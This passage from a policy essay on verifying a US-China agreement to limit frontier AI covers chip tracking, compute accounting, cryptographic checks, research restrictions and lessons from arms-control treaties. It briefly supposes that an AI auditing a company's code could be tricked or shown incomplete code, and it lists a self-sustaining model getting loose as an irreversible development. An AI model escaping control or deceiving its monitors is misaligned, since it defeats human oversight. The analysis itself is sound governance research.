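If inspectors track every new chip, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking is feasible because so few companies make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's technology, since in the worst case governments could halt production. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

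Chips already in use are harder to track. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, if the host country lets them in. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits. Each would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. But MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, published in March 2026, still lists better tamper-proofing as a requirement, because a well-resourced state could make today's chips report a false location.

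Military bases are a gap in all of this. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government enforces the rules at home, but don't say how the United States and China would each confirm that the other had done so.

### Confirming what the chips are used for

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so inspectors can't verify compliance just by counting chips. One solution is for the operator to log what every chip did and for inspectors to confirm as much of the log as they can. The operator then has to show that the chip hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

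This takes great precision at a large site. At the rate assumed above, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Inspectors must account for about 92% of that work to be sure that the unexplained part stays below 10²⁶ operations, or 99.92% if the limit is 10²⁴.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to confirm a log. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, but someone would have to build those first. They could measure power use and network traffic, though a determined state might disguise both. They could also restrict how much data passes between groups of chips. A low limit obstructs training one large model across many groups, which needs heavy traffic between them, but still lets the chips answer text questions. Imposing the limit requires physical access and only minor changes to existing equipment.

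A more ambitious design attaches a secure second processor to each chip to check its work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They expected the vast majority of the methods they surveyed to need years of research.

No operator will want to show a rival its code, data or models, but cryptography may let rivals check compliance without seeing them. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme in which the hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies the data in a computation without revealing them. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries oversee. Software there checks whether the data match the commitment and whether the work obeyed the rules, then releases only the verdict. The inspectors can also keep their tests secret,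 so the operator cannot prepare for them.

Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have already demonstrated a simpler version. They inspected the code together, then ran it on private data that none of them had to reveal. Harack thinks the underlying technology is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but would not rely on it against the United States or China.

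Experts disagree about whether anyone can build hardware that would withstand a great power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The hopeful assessments are also less independent of one another than they look. For instance, Aaron Scher worked on both MIRI's survey and the report by Harack and colleagues.

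If states don't trust any of these methods enough, operators can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. That would work today, but states would lose everything useful the chips could do, so they would probably accept it only if they were badly frightened.

### Noticing forbidden research

A limit on training compute becomes less effective if researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, so some proposed agreements, including a draft treaty from MIRI, would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help verify or enforce such restrictions.

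Several ways of checking compliance depend on people and could start quickly, such as interviewing researchers, ordinary espionage, and having employees in different departments sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. Whistleblowers could receive money, and their families could receive asylum. Scher offers the American securities regulator as a model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

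Other measures need development. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would have to be sure that it saw all the code and had not been tricked. Proving which data a model was trained on, or recognising a forbidden experiment from a chip's activity, needs substantial research, and Scher does not say when that research might be finished.

Small experiments are the weak point in verification. About half of the innovations behind two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, researchers often need larger experiments to learn whether an idea still works at scale, and inspectors would know whom to watch because only some tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Inspectors would lose that second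 advantage once AI can do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Even if every verification method worked, a state might refuse inspections because inspectors would learn more than whether it was complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

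In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access that the first state prefers to comply, much as deterrence required a minimum detection rate in the previous section. But access also exposes the first state's weaknesses, and above some maximum, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum access needed is above that maximum, no agreement is possible.

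Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterrence requires a 50% chance of detecting cheating. If satellites and spies provide a 55% chance, the states can agree without inspections. If they provide only 20%, the states need inspections, and can agree as long as enough access to raise the chance to 50% would not endanger the inspected state. But if any access that raises the chance above 40% would endanger it, both states will keep arming even though they would rather stop. Coe and Vaynman show that if access never endangered the inspected state, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

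Their historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and aircraft, but Britain feared that they would discover how poorly equipped it was. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 yet continued to obstruct inspectors, because Saddam Hussein thought their visits would help the United States overthrow him.

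In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987 after settling for narrower inspections and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

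Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", but their figures measure spending on weapons, not the share of rivalries that end in an agreement. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, largely without agreed limits, and the three sets of arms races in the paper account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off arose in some negotiations within those races, and other obstacles may have mattered too, so the 40% figure doesn't measure how much arming the trade-off caused.

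### Where AI data centres fit

The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI a framework from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares technologies on two features. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If the technology is integrated into many parts of the economy and the armed forces, the same access reveals more secrets.

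| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible if inspections are limited |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

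A technology's place in this table can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, and talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of this success to the change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites, and both probably helped.

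Daley places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Its exact position depends on what an agreement limits. A cap on the number of large data centres resembles a limit on warships, because the buildings are conspicuous but have many uses. A limit on training is much closer to a limit on cyber weapons, because inspectors would have to tell one computation from another inside a building that may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies.

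States could make inspections safer by keeping monitored chips away from military work. The Pentagon's use of commercial models for classified tasks works against this separation.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can narrow the range of agreements that states would accept. Daley considers a modest deal in which the United States and China each declare their large training runs in advance, so that neither surprises the other. To check the declarations, inspectors collect data on how each country uses its chips. With good enough AI analysis, the same data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. AI built a few years later may extract still more from the stored data.

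A state that fears this will hand over less information. The other side then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and politicians who dislike the deal demand more access, which makes the first state even more nervous. Suppose a set of logs gives inspectors a 60% chance of noticing a forbidden run, and better analysis would raise that to 80%. If the inspected state responds by withholding half of the logs and the chance falls to 40%, the better analysis has weakened the agreement.

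Daley reasons from the history of arms control, which is mixed, and has no measurements of this effect. Better satellites made missile limits easier to check without requiring either superpower to let inspectors in. The factory sensor of 1987 helped because it could be used to answer only one question. The danger therefore seems greatest with tools that extract more information from data a state hands over voluntarily.

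Daley's main remedy is monitoring that lets inspectors learn whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, while the state can check what information they kept. No one yet knows whether this would work against a determined government. Governments would also have to decide how much remaining doubt they can tolerate, and the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban showed that no instrument can settle that question.

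### How fast a compute threshold wears out

A fixed compute threshold protects less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If that factor stays at *g*, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ after log 100 ÷ log *g* years. That is about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and 1.1 years if *g* is 60.

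| Operations needed | Years from now, slowest estimate | Years from now, fastest estimate | H100s that could do this in nine and a half months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 10²³ | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10 |

As dangerous capabilities come to need less computation, governments can lower the legal threshold, but this doesn't help inspectors find the smaller sites that become dangerous. Once a capability needs only 10²⁵ operations, a site much too small for satellites to detect reliably could produce it within a year. Even at the slowest rate, the computation needed would fall about 240-fold during the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing verification.

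The table probably overstates what a small secret site could do, since some innovations help only in very large training runs. A ban on research would also slow the erosion. Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain would take about 11 years by the fastest estimate and 42 by the slowest. AI that can do the research itself could cancel most of that delay.

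### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Efficiency gains are one of 15 developments that Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett judges how easily governments could undo each one:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | States learn to defeat chip monitoring |
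| Compute thresholds | Algorithms become more efficient; new methods need far less training | Training spreads across small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one; its weights spread; a model that can sustain itself gets loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; more countries become AI powers, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

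Many of these developments make others worse. For example, untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, and states are more likely to refuse more intrusive inspections.

Training a dangerous model would be hard to undo because running the model takes far less hardware than training it. Training may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites. A government could delete the model but could not prove to a rival that no copy survived, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard disk. Barnett does not consider existing models this dangerous and would let people keep using them under an agreement.

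These ratings are one researcher's judgements about a strict regime built on compute thresholds. Governments that relied on liability or company reports would need much less monitoring, but they would also have much less assurance that others were complying.

Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence, since nobody knows where the points of no return are. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. Barnett also recommends doing research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China.

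These measures would cost far less than halting AI development. The recommendation to keep chip production concentrated by restricting exports of manufacturing equipment is the hardest to reconcile with the others, because such restrictions give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. An agreement would then need China's consent to monitor its chip factories too.

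## How past arms control and environmental agreements have fared

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, but researchers have measured the effects of only a few. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues combined the available evidence in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that put numbers on what a treaty had done, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

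Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. In these fields, treaties did better if they provided for enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

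That last result is worrying for AI, since most research on verifying an AI agreement concerns oversight and transparency. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* says that an arms agreement's viability may depend on whether a state can detect a serious violation, how soon it can do so, and how others respond. Inspectors help only with the first two. Trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties, probably because a country can respond to a broken promise on tariffs by raising its own tariffs.

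The study excluded treaties between two countries, so its results don't cover the American-Soviet missile treaties, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. "No measurable effect" can also mean that too few good studies exist. Encouragingly, agreements among fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those among hundreds.

### Whether treaties change what states do

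Governments choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members differ from the start, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* illustrates this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which all members except those that already had nuclear weapons when it was written promise not to acquire them. One country might join because it never wanted nuclear weapons. Another might want them but join under pressure from allies, and inspectors then hinder its efforts to build them. A third might join under one leader, and the next leader regrets it but fears that leaving would reveal a plan to build weapons. The treaty restrains only the second and third countries, but all three look the same in the data.

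Treaties usually look more effective than they are because the most willing states join. But self-selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that some repressive governments sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, which could explain why the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Their finding about enforcement has the same weakness, since governments may accept penalties only for promises they already mean to keep.

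Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can constrain its members even if it attracts states already willing to comply. They matched similar countries and found that a promise to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict ordinary foreign payments had a substantial effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used the same approach for the NPT, matching members with non-members that had been about as likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member.

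That is the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty works, but states hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching can't be complete. Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the NPT to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. Individual cases give a better idea of why some agreements held.

| Agreement | What the parties gained | How others could see cheating | What happened to violators | Result |
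|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Less fallout, lower tension | Sensors outside the country | Private complaints | Superpower tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Fewer nuclear rivals, help with nuclear power | International inspectors | Sanctions or air strikes by other states | Nine nuclear states today |
| American-Soviet missile treaties, 1972–2010 | Limits on the other side's missiles | Satellites, later also inspectors | Accusations, then withdrawal | Deep cuts, but no treaty in force since February 2026 |
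| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Protection from weapons most members didn't want | Ordinary spying | Almost nothing | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Protection from weapons of limited military use | International inspectors | Sanctions, lost voting rights | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some later attacks |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Less skin cancer, aid for poorer members | Air samples | Diplomatic pressure, with trade limits in reserve | Near-complete phase-out |

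### The test ban of 1963

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried through extra tests before the halt began. The pause was informal and unverified, yet CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that it held for nearly three years, under two American presidents, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. A pause in AI development could produce similar rushes before it starts and after it ends.

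A permanent ban on all nuclear tests required some way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. For the rest, the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It first asked for 20 visits a year, a figure based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By February 1963 it was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three (TIME, *World Test Ban Chronology*).

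President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, close to the two or three Nikita Khrushchev had offered. But Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see. He later wrote that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that he withdrew his offer on 15 July 1963. The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space, which needed no inspectors.

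The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because underground testing became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Some underground tests by both superpowers leaked radioactive material across borders, arguably in breach of the treaty. Each side detected the other's leaks and complained, but mostly in private. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" not to publicise them. An AI agreement that covered only what satellites can see might likewise move AI work to smaller sites.

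### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then and nine have them now, although dozens could build them. The gap between his forecast and the outcome is a poor measure of what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) achieved, because some countries held back for other reasons, such as American promises to defend them. Three of the nine nuclear-armed countries, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined the treaty.

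Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the five recognised nuclear states agreed to work towards disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology, and all other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Argentine critics called this unequal bargain "the disarmament of the disarmed", as the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* notes. Non-nuclear members also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). No country has built a nuclear weapon while under those inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006.

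After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators found that Iraq had a hidden nuclear weapons programme with a complete weapon design and was perhaps less than a year from a test. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites that Iraq declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then took on the duty of looking for undeclared sites too, and in 1997 it approved a protocol, since adopted by most members, that gives inspectors wider access. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

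The NPT sets no penalties for violations, so other states decide how to respond. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some under IAEA inspection. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites and that the IAEA can't verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. By November 2026 Iranian legislators were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026).

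The members' review conference that spring also failed, for the third time in a row, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's programme. A government asked to declare its AI data centres will notice that inspection did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack.

### Missile treaties between Washington and Moscow

The first American-Soviet missile agreements, in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. They did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile. A cap on training compute would similarly leave the computing power used after training unlimited.

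The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed a whole class of weapons. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Both sides benefited, because the treaty eliminated American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes and the Soviet SS-20s that threatened Western Europe. Thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years to check what left it, while their Soviet counterparts did the same in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*).

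Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted as long as both governments wanted them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

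*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia offered to respect the limits for another year, but nothing had replaced the treaty by the NPT conference in May. The United States wanted talks that included China. China's representative replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. China has far fewer warheads and is building more, so limits agreed early might keep its arsenal smaller. China could object for the same reason to an AI agreement that preserved an American lead.

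### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

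The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 15 years and faced almost no penalty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had no proof of its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Even then the American and British governments raised the violation privately, partly to protect their other dealings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

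The lack of inspectors also made it hard to tell when a country was complying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was cheating too until he visited American sites in 1991. Later talks on adding inspectors failed, and Daley lists disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls among the reasons. All three issues would come up again with AI.

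Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention created an inspectorate and persuaded the chemical industry to accept visits to its plants. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The treaty did less well against governments determined to cheat. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but it used sarin again in 2017, and Russia protected it in the UN Security Council. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that members don't use this right against a violator backed by a great power, and therefore want unusual activity at an AI data centre to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

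### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs and other ozone-depleting gases, shows that an agreement can work well when restraint costs countries little. Members have phased out 98% of these substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the main gases, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 in the 2000s.

Substitutes explain much of this success. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, had said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American officials estimated that the health benefits to the United States would far exceed its costs even if it acted alone, so the temptation to cheat was weak. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to switch.

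Scientists detected cheating on the Montreal Protocol from far away. Air samples showed that CFC-11 emissions in 2014–2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade. Researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

Frontier AI has no obvious substitute. Existing models or narrow systems for tasks such as drug design could provide some of its benefits, but a government that wants the strongest AI for its armed forces would not see them as a replacement.

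### What inspection regimes have in common

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties among many states used an international body's inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times as often as two-party treaties. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

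All ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and sensors came from two-party treaties, as did all seven that banned concealment. The United States and China could copy these clauses with little effort, for example by promising not to disguise large data centres.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate because they have a worldwide AI treaty in mind. If the first agreement were only between the United States and China, the paper's data would support mutual inspection instead. The data are counts of what negotiators wrote into treaties, so they don't show whether the inspections worked.

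An international inspectorate would also struggle to recruit. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Three precedents that sceptics cite

People who distrust an AI treaty often cite the Treaty of Versailles as evidence that arms control treaties disarm only the states that honour them. The 1919 treaty limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, then rearmed openly under Hitler.

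The evidence better fits the explanation that Versailles failed because of how other states responded to Germany's violations, a problem that improved monitoring can't solve. The victors imposed the treaty on Germany, so it was never an agreement that both sides preferred to keep. Allied inspectors noticed many of the violations before they left in 1927, and Hitler publicly announced his new air force and conscript army in 1935. Within months, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build beyond the Versailles limits.

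The second precedent is Soviet cheating, which was worst where other states could not verify compliance. Besides developing biological weapons, the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile-defence treaty, as it admitted in 1989. Yet it also destroyed its 1,846 missiles under American inspection and mostly kept to the numerical limits that satellites could check. The missile that led to the end of the intermediate-range treaty also fits this pattern, since by the American account Russia began flight-testing it in 2008, seven years after inspections ended. This history is a good reason to reject an AI agreement that lacks verification, but only a weak one if the agreement includes it.

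The third precedent, Atoms for Peace, is the most troubling. Under this programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology, hoping to steer other countries away from weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked.

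The same initiative led to the IAEA, and the nuclear states would have had less to trade for inspections without civilian technology to offer. Still, India's test is a reason for caution about offering countries the very technology an AI treaty is meant to control in exchange for joining it. Some people have proposed that the United States relax its chip export controls in return for a safety treaty with China, but China would keep the chips if it then broke the treaty.

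### How far the comparison with AI holds

Two features of AI favour an agreement. Only the United States and China lead the field, whereas the multilateral treaties above all needed more parties. A handful of companies make the advanced chips, just as a few firms made most CFCs and few countries could enrich uranium. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the investor and film-maker Charles Ferguson (2026) grants that the nuclear regime was remarkably successful but thinks limits on AI would be nearly impossible to verify reliably, because software and data are easy to hide or falsify. That objection applies much more strongly to limits on research than to limits on large data centres.

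AI also differs from nuclear weapons in serious ways. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023: private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. AI is also commercially valuable, so restraint has a continuing financial cost that forgoing a warhead does not.

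Speed may be the hardest of these to handle. The test-ban talks took five years and still left out underground tests, and an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a full ban. Rules on AI would need changing every year or two. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial model, because its members can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote without negotiating a new treaty. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and by 1992 rich countries had promised to stop production by 1996. But substitutes for CFCs were getting cheaper as the limits tightened, whereas a compute threshold has to fall just to provide the same protection, and the reward for breaking it may be growing.

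AI also lacks the rough balance that made the missile treaties possible. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, and a few hundred extra warheads would not have changed that. Nobody knows of a comparable point in AI beyond which a lead stops mattering.

Not every agreement has required parity. The United States was well ahead when it signed the test ban in 1963, and the NPT is unequal by design, but the weaker parties benefited in other ways. The test ban let the Soviet Union avoid inspections and isolate China, which was preparing its first nuclear test. The NPT gave its non-nuclear members civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build nuclear weapons.

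## What states have agreed on AI so far

Governments began signing statements about frontier AI in November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the nuclear test ban of 1963 came 18 years after the first atomic bomb. But no agreement between states yet limits how capable AI may become.

### A scale of commitment

Talking takes only officials' time. A government that promises to warn others of incidents gives up some secrecy at an embarrassing moment. Shared tests require more, because officials have to show each other how they measure a model and what they found. A declared limit is a promise not to do something, and a verified limit adds a way for others to check.

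| Commitment | Among many states | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Declarations at four AI summits, 2023–2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue, September 2026 |
| Warning of incidents | Paris Call, November 2026 | Incident channel, September 2026 |
| Shared tests | Joint tests by government institutes | None, though Washington expects to exchange methods |
| Declared limits | Council of Europe convention, on uses that threaten human rights | Human control over nuclear use, November 2024; human involvement in military AI, November 2026 |
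| Verified limits | None | None |

A commitment further down the table doesn't always demand more of a state. A state can easily declare a limit on something it never wanted to do, while giving an honest warning about its own runaway model could be hard. A commitment's place in the table doesn't show its legal force either. The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty listed, yet it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

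### Summits and declarations

At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the danger and meet again. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. A group of governments that did not include China also agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit.

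That summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the February 2026 New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Over the four summits, catastrophic risk received less attention even as the number of signatories grew.

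Government testing institutes have done more practical work. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments that wanted to agree on what level of capability is dangerous would first have to solve that problem. The institutes belong to an international network that does not include China.

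The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but it excludes national defence and lets them exempt national-security work, so it doesn't cover the activities that rival states fear most in each other. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It could give developing countries more of a say and better access to the technology, but China did not propose it as a way to limit frontier AI.

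Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

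The UN can convene nearly every government, but it usually decides by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, made this criticism in an analysis written before September 2026 and concluded that no international body had yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

### Washington and Beijing before September 2026

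American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a day of talks on AI, and no second round followed. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance, and it covers only the final decision. An AI system could still analyse the satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject its advice. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet warning system in 1983 partly because he knew how it worked, but a president with formal control of the decision may not know enough about an AI system to doubt its advice.

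Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

### The September summit

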